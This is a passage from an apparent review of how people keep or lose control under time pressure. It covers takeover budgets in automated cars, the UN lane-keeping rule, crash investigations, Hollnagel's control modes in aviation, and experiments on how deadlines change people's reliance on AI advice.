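The car would estimate how long this driver needs to take over in this situation, using cameras in the cabin, sensors in the wheel and pedals, and data on the surrounding traffic. It would then add a margin for the manoeuvre and for errors in the estimate. For example, if the car predicted 2 seconds for an attentive driver and 5 for one holding a tablet, and the margin was 6 seconds, it would sound the request 8 seconds ahead for the first driver and 11 for the second.

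The case for adapting the budget rests partly on the idea that a long one does harm. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes improve as the budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, or put off responding. But the review gives no fitted numbers for this curve, and some of its evidence goes against an early peak, including an experiment in which older drivers preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

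Tanshi and Söffker tried to identify situations in which 7 seconds is too long. Seventy drivers aged 19 to 41 read or proofread on a fixed screen, then took over driving in eight simulated situations, such as a stationary vehicle ahead or a right turn at a junction. They concluded that 7 seconds suited speeds of 80 to 130 km/h with up to two other road users involved, and was too long for simpler cases. But every driver had 7 seconds, so the experiment could not show that anyone would have done better with less. It did show that drivers use the time differently, depending mainly on their speed relative to other vehicles.

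An adaptive budget lets the car delay its request when the driver is alert, but at a given speed it cannot give a distracted driver more time than the range of the car's sensors allows. At 30 metres per second, an 11-second budget requires the car to detect roadworks 330 metres away, and the motorway car had only 350 metres in total. If its sensors cannot detect them that far ahead, the car has to slow down or keep the driver from becoming so distracted.

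An adaptive time budget shifts the risk from slow drivers to those the car wrongly predicts will be fast. Liang and colleagues recognise that such an error could leave the manufacturer partly liable for a crash. Until someone has tested these predictions on ordinary drivers, it seems safer to use them only to lengthen a generous fixed budget.

### The UN rule for automated lane keeping

Regulators have had to choose a number despite this uncertainty. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that have a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version took effect in January 2021 and limited these systems to 60 km/h. The current series of amendments, in force since January 2023, allows speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. The United Nations lists 57 parties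 to the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States.

The regulation's term for a takeover request is a transition demand. If nobody responds, the sequence is as follows:

| Time after the demand starts | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Give a visual signal with sound, vibration or both, and switch off films and other entertainment on its own screens |
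| By 4 seconds | Escalate the warning and add vibration or another signal the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights on |
| End of the manoeuvre | Stand still until someone drives it away |

In the minimum risk manoeuvre, the car slows at no more than about 4 metres per second squared and stops in the safest place it can reach. If it cannot change lanes by itself, it stops in its own lane. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once instead of waiting 10 seconds.

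These 10 seconds are the shortest time before the car gives up on the driver. They are not always a time budget in the sense of the experiments. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car has to sound the demand early enough to come to a standstill before it gets there. At constant speed for 10 seconds and then braking at 4 metres per second squared, the distance is:

distance = 10 × speed + speed² ÷ (2 × 4)

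At 130 km/h, or 36 metres per second, this comes to about 525 metres and 19 seconds. For an event the car could not foresee, the regulation only requires the car to sound the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation gives road construction as an example. The motorway car sounded the request 305 metres from the cones, but at 30 metres per second the full sequence would have needed 412 metres. A car that followed the regulation would have to slow down earlier, or make an emergency stop if its driver did nothing.

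The regulation also has to define when the driver has taken over. Braking without holding the wheel overrides the car's control of speed but does not switch the system off, so the car keeps steering. During a transition demand, a driver can take over fully by gripping the wheel if the car confirms that they are attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Formal transfer can therefore happen before the first deliberate steering input, which is when most researchers stop timing. Checking the driver's gaze makes it less likely that a startled driver who grabs the wheel gets control without having looked, but it does not establish that the driver has understood the traffic.

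Before any transition demand, the car must keep checking that the driver can respond. It must have detected at least two signs of this in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it sounds a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep could travel for 55 seconds (30, then 15, then 10) before the car starts to stop, which is about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h. This is acceptable only because the automation must handle every situation in the meantime, including emergencies.

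Proposals from 2026 would not change these times. In May, the United Kingdom proposed changing how critical incidents are reported and some of the wording, according to *UN R157* (2026) by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. In September, a UN working party agreed on supplements about manufacturers' safety management and about cars approved for use in several countries. GlobalAutoRegs lists a vote on them for March 2027.

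### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 analysis used a real car. Simulators let researchers repeat a dangerous situation exactly and without risk, but participants know they cannot be hurt, which may make them slower to act. The kind of simulator made no significant difference in the model by Zhang and colleagues, but this is only slightly reassuring because no simulator puts participants in real danger. Zhang and colleagues expect simulators to be more reliable on the direction of an effect than on the exact number of seconds.

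The largest set of road data in these reviews comes from Favarò and colleagues, who in 2019 reported 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the 2019 analysis, and concluded that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

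The road may not be the reason for the difference. The drivers on the road were probably test drivers, whose job was to watch the automation and step in, while many participants in the simulators were reading or playing games. The overall average also depends on which manufacturer reported the most cases. Given the range of the four means, the slowest manufacturer can have reported at most about one takeover in seven. A fair comparison would test the same kind of driver, with the same task and time budget, in a simulator and on a road.

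Experiments on real roads and test tracks support some of the simulator results. Tanshi and Söffker cite a road experiment in which drivers who had looked at the road less took longer to take over. Neither kind of experiment can reproduce the case that worries safety engineers most, an untrained driver who has stopped paying attention after months of trouble-free use, so investigators have to study crashes to learn about it.

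### Transfers in the last second

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat at the wheel to watch the automation and intervene. The NTSB, which also investigates road crashes, reconstructed the sequence from the car's data and a video of the operator:

| Time relative to impact (seconds) | Event |
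|---|---|
| −5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the automation classifies her as a vehicle |
| −5.2 to −1.5 | Automation changes its classification several times and does not predict that she will cross |
| −1.2 | Automation recognises a collision course, but its design holds back hard braking for one second |
| About −1 | Operator looks up |
| −0.2 | Alert sounds, and the car begins to slow down |
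| −0.02 | Operator turns the wheel, which switches the automation off |
| +0.7 | Operator brakes |

The takeover time, measured as usual from the alert to the first steering input, was 0.18 seconds, far below the fastest mean in the 129 studies. The operator formally had control of the car when it hit Herzberg, but had probably steered because they saw her, since nobody responds to a sound that quickly.

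By the time the automation recognised the danger, braking could no longer prevent the crash. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second, and would have needed 28 metres to stop under hard braking of 7 metres per second squared. It covered that distance in 1.4 seconds at full speed, so braking had to start at least that long before impact for the car to stop short of the pedestrian. The automation recognised the danger later than that, and its alert came more than a second too late. An operator who had been watching the road could still have acted in time. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to do so because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber's weak supervision of its operators.

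Crashes with Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system, show the same pattern on a larger scale. In 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles at the roadside. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds.

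The late switch-off can mislead anyone who counts only the crashes in which the automation was on at impact. NHTSA's crash reporting order therefore covers crashes in which the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The switch-off did not change who was formally responsible, because a level 2 driver has to supervise the car throughout. It also does not prove that Tesla meant to keep Autopilot out of the crash records, since a system may switch off in a situation it cannot handle.

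The 8 seconds are longer than most of the time budgets in the experiments, yet these drivers did not use them. They received no takeover request, so they had to notice the danger themselves while the car appeared to be working normally. A takeover time measured from a loud alert does not show how long it takes to notice a danger without one.

The UN regulation deals with last-second transfers by letting the automation delay its own switch-off during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk of collision has passed. It also requires emergency braking to remain available after the driver takes over. Investigators can usefully mark on the timeline both when control formally changed hands and when the new holder could last have changed the outcome. In Tempe, that last opportunity came about 1.4 seconds before the formal handover.

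## Judging how orderly control remains as time runs short

Two drivers who both take over within three seconds can still control their cars very differently. One has looked at the next lane and knows what to do after braking, while the other steers away from whatever is in front. Hollnagel's contextual control model, which also includes the times to evaluate and select, grades this difference in four control modes:

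| Control mode | Goals | Time, as the operator sees it | Basis for choosing an action | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | More than enough | Predictions | Elaborate |
| Tactical | Several, but limited | Enough | Plans and experience | Detailed |
| Opportunistic | One or two, perhaps competing | Barely enough | Habit and association | Concrete effects only |
| Scrambled | One, perhaps irrelevant to the task | Too little | Random | Rudimentary |

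In the motorway episode, the driver steered towards the van because the cones held her attention, which is typical of opportunistic control. But she had already braked, and this gave her time to wait for the van and change lanes properly, which looks tactical. A driver who had heard about the roadworks beforehand and taken another route would have been in strategic control. A driver who jerked the wheel one way and then the other would have been in scrambled control.

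People change control modes mainly because of how much time they think they have. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues (2001), in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, describe how the cycle of lost time and lost control can also run in reverse. A successful action brings the goal closer, so people feel they have more time to plan the next one. How much time they think they have depends on the actual time, the speed of the process, the operator's competence, the help available and the design of the controls.

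In 1993, Hollnagel called strategic control the ideal to strive for. Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson (2012) point out in *How to assess team performance in terms of control* that his later work with Woods does not rank any control mode as preferable, because the right one depends on the situation. The later view is easier to defend, since a driver with two seconds left to react does better to brake out of habit than to compare routes.

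### Coding a mode from a recording

An observer cannot see how much time someone thinks they have. Lindbom and colleagues therefore looked for signs that a video can show:

| Sign | Strategic | Tactical | Opportunistic | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for information | For now and later, from all sources | For now and later, from a few sources | Only for now | No |
| Weighs alternatives | Yes | Yes | Takes the first one | Has none |
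| Follows a known procedure | No | Yes | No | No |
| Drops a plan when an alarm or telephone rings | No | No | Yes | No |

They tried the signs on 22 fire officers in two groups, who acted as a remote command staff for a plane crash and an accident with a chemical truck. An evaluator coded the video in five-minute intervals. Each group also filled in a questionnaire afterwards about things the video could not show, such as whether they had had enough time. The two sources count equally:

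score for a mode = signs pointing to it ÷ 4 + answers pointing to it ÷ 9

The mode with the highest score wins. These are two successive intervals for one group:

| Minutes | Strategic | Tactical | Opportunistic | Scrambled | Coded as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.31 | Opportunistic |
| 30–35 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.56 | Scrambled |

In the second interval, the group had trouble sharing information and did not seek any, which counts as scrambled control. It also used the right staff tools, which counts as tactical control. The evaluator could not judge the other two signs, so the two modes would have tied on the video alone. The questionnaire broke the tie, although its answers covered a longer part of the exercise and were the same for both intervals.

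Lindbom and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator constructs a control mode rather than observing it, and nobody checked whether a second evaluator would have constructed the same one. The group that stayed in tactical control throughout the simulated plane crash was also the one the instructors generally considered better. But the exercise staff added pressure when a group coped well, so the two groups did not face the same task.

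### Moving one step at a time

Hollnagel expected people to pass through the modes in order, apart from some direct moves between tactical and scrambled control. Stanton and colleagues describe their experiment as the first independent test of the model. They asked 24 teams of four to run a simulated gas network for about an hour. Each member controlled one area and had to keep the pressure within limits while demand changed without warning. Half the teams worked in one room, and half worked in separate rooms with telephones and video. A researcher watched the recordings and gave each minute a mode. The table shows how often teams moved between each pair of modes, towards less control or towards more:

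| Pair of modes | Towards less control | Towards more control |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic and tactical | 17 | 5 |
| Tactical and opportunistic | 87 | 77 |
| Opportunistic and scrambled | 44 | 45 |
| Strategic and opportunistic | 2 | 0 |
| Tactical and scrambled | 3 | 0 |
| Strategic and scrambled | 0 | 0 |

Of the 280 transitions, 275 were between neighbouring modes, compared with about 165 expected if teams leaving a mode had been equally likely to enter any of the other three. Teams recovered from scrambled control about as often as they fell into it, but they left strategic control 19 times and returned to it only 5 times.

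This clearly supports gradual movement, but the coding method may have made the movement look more gradual than it was. Suppose a team loses its plan halfway through a minute and drops straight from tactical to scrambled control. The coder might rate that mixed minute as opportunistic, so that one jump looks like two steps. A few seconds of scrambled control might not show up in the ratings at all. A coder who knows that the modes form a scale may also smooth out sudden changes without meaning to.

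To check reliability, a second researcher coded three of the 24 tapes, and the two sets of codes had a correlation of 0.79. The correlation shows that the coders ranked the minutes in a similar order, but not how often they chose the same mode. If one coder had rated every minute one mode lower than the other did, the correlation would have been perfect even though they never chose the same mode.

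The participants were also very different from control-room crews. Of the 96, 73 were students, about half had no engineering experience, and all had only an hour's training on the task. Experienced operators can rely on practised procedures, so they might stay in tactical control for longer or return to it more directly.

The control modes distinguished between working conditions. Teams in one room spent more time in tactical control than separated teams with an abstract display, and less time in scrambled control than separated teams with a picture of the network. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because each condition had six teams and the coder could see where people were sitting.

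### Four loops at once

A single mode is a crude summary of what an operator is doing. A pilot can hold a heading precisely while having no idea where to land. Hollnagel's extended control model therefore describes control as four loops that run at the same time:

| Loop | What it does | In the cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Sets goals and weighs them against each other | Choosing an airport |
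| Monitoring | Plans how to reach the goals and follows progress | Planning a route, checking weather and fuel |
| Regulating | Carries out the plan and sets values to aim for | Selecting a speed, running a checklist |
| Tracking | Acts directly on the process | Moving the controls, by hand or by autopilot |

Each loop sets a goal for the one below it, and feedback from the lower loops shows whether that goal is realistic. For example, if the engines cannot deliver the selected speed, the crew may have to change the route or even the airport. Automation can run some of the loops while people run the others. The loops describe continuing activities, whereas the scores in the Joint Control Framework place individual perceptions, decisions and actions on six levels.

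### Airline crews and unexpected failures

Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026) applied both models to airline pilots in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*. Twelve crews flew a Boeing 747 simulator and ten flew an Airbus A330 simulator.

The 747 crews were about to land when the wind shifted and visibility dropped, which forced them to break off the approach. The autopilot then failed to follow the selected heading. During the climb, a bird strike stopped one engine and damaged two others, which surged until the crew reduced thrust.

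Three raters worked out how to assign activities to the four loops, using recordings of two crews, and refined the rules by consensus as they coded the others. Two raters also graded the control mode in each phase. They considered how much time the crew seemed to have, how it checked results and how it chose actions, but made little use of the number of goals because it was hard to define. Separately, three industry experts ticked off desirable actions, seven for managing the engines and eight for the second approach. The table shows the share that each crew carried out:

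| Crew | Mode, engines | Expert score | Mode, second approach | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tactical | 57% | Tactical | 63% |
| 2 | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 29% | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 63% |
| 4 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 43% | Opportunistic, partly scrambled | 0% |
| 5 | Scrambled to opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 38% |
| 6 | Tactical to strategic | 71% | Tactical to strategic | 75% |
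| 8 | Opportunistic | 57% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 50% |
| 10 | Strategic, partly tactical | 57% | Strategic, then tactical | 75% |
| 11 | Opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, then strategic | 75% |
| 12 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 14% | Scrambled, partly opportunistic | 13% |

While managing the engines, the three crews mainly in tactical or strategic control carried out an average of 62% of the desirable actions, and the other six carried out about a third. On the second approach, six crews were mainly in tactical or strategic control and averaged 63%, and the other three averaged 25%.

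This agreement looks stronger than it is, for two reasons. Woltjer and colleagues graded only nine of the 12 crews, chosen from the high and low ends of the expert scores, and leaving out the middle makes any link look clearer. The two assessments also overlap, because the experts gave points for reviewing the aircraft's condition and discussing options, which are signs of a higher control mode. Neither assessment measured how safe the landing was. The researchers ran no statistical test because neither scale has equal steps.

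The descriptions of the crews are more informative than the scores. Crew 6 assessed the engines and acted, did both again, and then reviewed what it had done. Crew 5 discussed the engines at length but did little. Crew 12 acted at once, checked little and turned towards the runway early, which left too little time for everything else. In the stronger crews, decisions passed down through the loops to become actions, and what the crew noticed passed back up and changed the plan. The weaker crews got stuck in either discussion or handling the aircraft.

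Soon after the A330 crews left Amsterdam, an engine overheated, and then a lightning strike made the automatic thrust control unreliable. A storm was approaching Amsterdam, and the weather was better at other airports. The published results cover nine of the ten crews. The four that experts scored highest for anticipation all landed at Brussels. The other five headed back to Amsterdam. Four of them landed there, and one gave up after two attempts and went to Brussels.

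The crews that landed at Brussels checked the weather elsewhere early and decided sooner. Some of the Amsterdam crews focused on the engines, the descent and nearby clouds, and discussed where to land only when they were close to Amsterdam and the weather there surprised them. Others chose Amsterdam quickly without considering anywhere else. In the five minutes after deciding to abandon the flight, physical actions and other immediate tasks made up 48% of the Amsterdam group's activities, compared with 24% of the Brussels group's.

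The link with the expert scores is partly circular, because one of the six scored items was whether the crew avoided landing at Amsterdam. Without that item, one Brussels crew ties with one Amsterdam crew at three out of five, but the other three Brussels crews stay ahead. The researchers also found no clear pattern when they plotted short-term and long-term planning. They identified the strategies only after grouping the crews by score, so the strategies would need testing on new crews.

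### Coding Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. BEA, the French air accident investigator, published its final report in 2012.

In the minutes before the failure, the co-pilots discussed the weather, warned the cabin crew about turbulence, turned slightly left and reduced speed. That looks like tactical control. The table gives one possible coding of what followed:

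| Time | What the recorders captured | Possible mode | What depends on inference or hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05–2:10:15 | Autopilot disconnects; the pilot flying takes over, corrects a roll and pulls the nose up | Opportunistic | Why he pulled up |
| 2:10:16–2:10:50 | Pilots notice that the speeds are wrong; the other co-pilot reads out fault messages in no clear order, notices the climb and asks his colleague to descend | Opportunistic, partly tactical | That a procedure for unreliable speed fitted the case |
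| 2:10:51–2:11:41 | Stall warning sounds continuously; the pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps pulling up; his colleague calls the captain and briefly takes control | Opportunistic, then scrambled | That the warning was correct |
| 2:11:42–2:14:28 | Captain returns; the aircraft falls at about 10,000 feet per minute while the warning stops and starts; both pilots move their controls at once near the end | Scrambled or opportunistic | Whether their actions were random |

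The last period is the hardest to code. The aircraft's computers rejected the readings used for the stall warning whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, as he should have, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling up, which silenced it. This was a response to the most noticeable signal in the cockpit, so it fits opportunistic control better than scrambled control, even though it looks like the worst possible choice to someone who knows how the system worked.

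BEA describes the crew's situation in similar terms, writing that without a plan, managing a situation becomes "reactive or even random". Hollnagel's model puts reactive and random behaviour in different modes, but a flight recorder cannot show whether an action had a reason. The recorders also did not store the speed displayed to the pilot flying or the position of the flight director bars, which show pilots which way to steer. BEA thinks the bars may have encouraged him to pull up.

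The extended model is easier to apply, because it relies more on what the pilots said and did. The pilot flying was keeping the wings level, which is tracking. His colleague was trying to find out which systems had failed, which is monitoring. The two did little regulating, because neither named a nose angle and a thrust setting to hold. The procedure for unreliable speed would have provided both. When the second co-pilot asked for a descent, he gave no figure to aim for.

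Hindsight affects how analysts judge even the second period, when the pilots failed to use that procedure. BEA studied earlier flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise, and found that none of the crews performed the emergency manoeuvre for that failure. Almost all the crews that heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. An analyst who treats ignoring the warning as a sign of scrambled control has to code those flights the same way, even though none had a comparable accident. A safeguard is to have a second person code the recording one interval at a time, without knowing how the flight ended.

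The length of the coding interval also matters. The flight lasted 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, so Lindbom and colleagues' five-minute intervals would give that whole period a single mode. Stanton and colleagues' one-minute intervals would give a single code to the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, even though the crew lost its best chance of an easy recovery in that time.

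### Explanation or description

It is circular to say that a crew lost control because it was in scrambled control if the only evidence for the mode is the crew's disorderly actions. The model explains something only if an analyst can measure a cause, such as time pressure, separately from the mode, and the mode separately from the outcome.

In *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*, Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues asked 16 students to reschedule a small airline's flights after a disruption, with time limits of 3, 8, 13 and 18 minutes in varying order. The students rated their own control mode on a scale, and reported a lower mode with 3 minutes than with 13 or 18. In a final run, the researchers announced a bomb threat after two minutes, and 10 of the 16 students reported changing modes.

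The experiment therefore supports the claim that time affects the control mode, at least as people perceive it. But the students had read Hollnagel's descriptions first and may have rated themselves as they thought someone in a hurry should.

The link between control mode and performance was weaker. Students in scrambled control did worse than those in opportunistic control, but performance did not differ overall across the modes. Some of the poor solutions came from students who reported tactical control when they had only three minutes. Feigh and colleagues suggest that these students tried something too ambitious for the time, which supports the view that a higher mode is not always better.

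Losing control can also cause a lack of time. The best 747 crews had enough time partly because they made time before starting their second approach, while Crew 12 used up the time it had. On Air France 447, BEA concluded that poor understanding and the breakdown of cooperation between the pilots "fed on each other". This fits Hollnagel's idea of a cycle, but makes it hard to tell whether lack of time caused the loss of control or resulted from it.

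For now, the evidence supports the modes better as a description than as an explanation. They are useful for comparing crews or choosing which minutes of a recording to study closely. *Modeling Work for Cognitive Work Support System Design in Operational Control Centers* uses them descriptively, to organise the patterns of activity that researchers observed in airline operations. An investigator still has to explain each change of mode by what the operators saw, knew and had time to do.

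### Designing for more than one mode

A tool that helps people when they have plenty of time can hinder them when they are short of it. Feigh and Pritchett, in *Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations*, observed this problem among managers who handle delays at large airlines, often with 40 to 50 departures an hour. A manager may consult colleagues and compare several solutions on a quiet day, but simply delay the whole fleet by an hour on a bad one.

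Most decision aids suit the quiet day. They assume that the user has time to describe the problem fully and compare the computer's answers. Feigh and Pritchett propose a separate set of functions for each mode that they think a system can support:

| Mode | What the system should offer |
|---|---|
| Strategic | Many solutions, calculated for different goals, with weights that the manager can change |
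| Tactical | Help with following a procedure, a warning when it no longer applies, and a check of the finished solution |
| Opportunistic | The flight in most trouble, a single click to delay or cancel it, and a check against a few minimum requirements |

In tactical control, a solution the manager understands may be more useful than a better one that takes too long to check. Feigh and Pritchett believe such a system cannot help people in scrambled control, so the best a designer can do is keep people from reaching it.

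Ideally, the system would recognise the manager's mode and adapt, but in the student experiment no measure of computer use, including the pace of mouse clicks, revealed the mode reliably. Feigh and Pritchett therefore planned to let users switch modes themselves, and to test the idea with airline managers. Letting users switch avoids unexpected screen changes, but it adds a decision when they have least time for one. The experiment also suggests that some people would choose too ambitious a mode.

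Feigh and colleagues mention a simpler option, a single display with the most urgent information in the centre and tools for exploring alternatives around it. Nobody has to switch displays, and someone short of time can ignore the surrounding tools. This seems safer when the pressure can change within seconds, as long as the right information is in the centre. On Air France 447, the computers detected that the speed readings disagreed but showed the crew only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The pilots received no message that the speeds were unreliable, and the flight director bars kept reappearing in the middle of their screens.

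## Testing how deadlines change reliance on AI advice

An AI can also gain control when it only recommends and a person makes the formal decision, as may happen in fraud checks, hospitals and control rooms. Suppose an operator needs 12 seconds to read a case, 3 to read the AI's recommendation, 8 to compare the two and 1 to click. A 30-second deadline leaves enough time to check the recommendation and reject it. If the deadline is 10 seconds, an operator who reads the recommendation and clicks has time to read only half of the case. The AI's recommendation then usually determines the outcome, although no handover has taken place and the log records a human decision every time.

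Researchers call it overreliance when people follow wrong advice, and underreliance when they reject correct advice. A deadline can cause either.

### Why people in a hurry follow advice

Under time pressure, people's attention narrows to the most noticeable cues, and they gather less evidence before they decide. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) describe both effects, which resemble opportunistic control, in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*. An AI's recommendation is often the most noticeable thing on the screen, and when people need less evidence to decide, it may be enough by itself. The effects depend on experience, because experts often know shortcuts that work well in a hurry.

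Another mechanism is anchoring. People who see an answer first tend to start from it and adjust, and they stop as soon as they reach something plausible. Adjusting takes time, so a deadline can leave them closer to where they started. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, model this by giving a weight to each source of belief:

final odds = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the advice)^β × (prior odds)^γ

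All three weights are 1 for someone who combines the sources correctly, and β is above 1 for someone anchored to the advice. For example, an operator with no prior leaning finds that the evidence favours rejecting a request by 4 to 1. An AI that is right 70% of the time recommends accepting it, which gives odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1, in favour of accepting. The operator should reject the request, because the combined odds are 4 ÷ 2.3, or about 1.7 to 1, in favour of rejecting. If β is 2, the odds from the advice are squared to about 5.4 to 1, which outweighs the evidence, so the operator accepts.

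An unbiased operator may also accept if the deadline leaves time for only half of the evidence. If that half favours rejecting by 2 to 1, the advice outweighs it, and accepting is the better choice given what the operator knows. Rastogi and colleagues measure anchoring by agreement with the AI, but agreement also rises when people have less evidence of their own. More time helps an operator who has not read all the evidence, while an anchored operator may do better to see the advice later.

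Checking advice also takes time. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots had to choose an airport in an emergency. Those who received only a recommendation had to verify it first, so they were no faster than those whose system had helped them prepare a plan beforehand. Someone without time to check the advice can accept it unchecked or ignore it.

### Measuring the shift

Overall agreement is a poor measure of reliance. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) used an AI that was right 60% of the time. Ideally, people would agree with it in 60% of cases, but they could reach that figure while accepting many of its errors and rejecting much of its good advice. The analyst therefore needs two agreement rates at each deadline, one for right advice and one for wrong advice. For decisions with two options, Rastogi and colleagues relate them to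 accuracy:

accuracy = q × agreement with right advice + (1 − q) × (1 − agreement with wrong advice)

Here q is the share of cases in which the AI is right. The table shows invented results for 100 cases, with the AI right in 70 of them:

| Deadline (seconds) | Agrees with right advice | Agrees with wrong advice | Overall agreement | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
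| 30 | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 72% | 84% | 78% |
| 15 | 65 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| 5 | 67 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 91% | 73% | 58% |

As the deadline shortens, agreement with the AI rises by 19 percentage points and accuracy falls by 11. The third column shows the loss of control most clearly. The operator stops 21 of the AI's 30 errors with 30 seconds to decide, but only 6 with 5 seconds. Yet the advice helps more at the short deadline, where it adds 15 points to the operator's accuracy instead of 6, so taking the AI away would make these hurried decisions worse.

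The same behaviour can improve accuracy if the AI is more reliable. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, these agreement rates would give an accuracy of 89% at 30 seconds and 92% at 5 seconds. The two deadlines would give equal accuracy with an AI that is right about 90% of the time. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, so a designer who is more worried about one kind of error should count it separately.

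A good test also includes people working without AI at each deadline, since people often reach the same answer as the AI on their own. It should count missed deadlines separately, because if the system carries out the recommendation when time runs out, an operator who never answered will appear to have agreed. Overreliance is hardest to measure when the AI is good, because a 95% reliable AI makes only about 20 errors in 400 cases. Researchers can add more errors, but participants who notice many of them may stop trusting the AI.

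### Reliable and unreliable aids

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of a diagnostic aid, and varied the time pressure and the aid's reliability. Participants depended on the aid more under time pressure. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not, as the formula predicts.

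*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* reports that Rice and Keller also found that a deadline can correct underreliance. When people had enough time, they tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it and matched or exceeded its performance. But a deadline helps only while the aid stays reliable, and people in a hurry are badly placed to notice when it no longer is.

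Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, asked participants to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. With 12 seconds per decision instead of 25, participants used the advice less accurately and detected fewer of its errors. They used it more accurately when the automation was more transparent. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), explanations improved people's use of advice in some combinations with time limits and payment, but worsened it in others.

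### More time for doubtful cases

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether extra time weakens anchoring. They asked 47 online participants to predict whether students would pass a course from ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case and saw an AI's prediction from the start. The researchers had told them that the AI was 85% accurate, but it was right in only 58% of the test cases, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct predictions.

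Participants accepted 52% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25, so overreliance fell with more time. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time at every deadline. Extra time therefore helped mainly where people knew enough to spot the mistake. The estimated effect is one percentage point per extra second, but its size is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8) because each participant saw only two reversed predictions per deadline.

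Time is often limited, so Rastogi and colleagues proposed spending it where the AI is least sure. They proved that this is the best policy if two conditions hold: more time never hurts when the AI's confidence is low, and never helps when it is high. They then tested it on 479 people, using an AI that was right in 60% of cases and lacked three facts that the participants had. These are the shares of correct answers:

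| Group | Seconds per case | All cases | AI wrong, with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The policy made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Adding the confidence label helped when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, but people without AI did far better in those cases with the same 25 seconds. No group saw the label without the changed deadlines, so the label may have produced the whole improvement. A designer could try the label first, since it takes almost none of the operator's time.

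The short deadline did not work as planned either. When the AI was confident, people given 10 seconds agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 88% for people who always had 17.5 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that participants came to distrust the AI because its weakest predictions were the only ones they had plenty of time to examine. The AI was also wrong in 30% of the cases where it was confident, so hurrying through them was not especially safe.

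### Advice before or after a first answer

Another way to limit anchoring is to ask for the person's own answer first. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) compared this order with showing the AI's advice first, using a logic puzzle about choosing medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers gave half credit for a second-best answer, and counted an answer as overreliance if it matched an AI recommendation that was not the best medicine.

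In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which they could exceed, and others saw no timer. The table shows the averages without and with the timer:

| Advice | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | |
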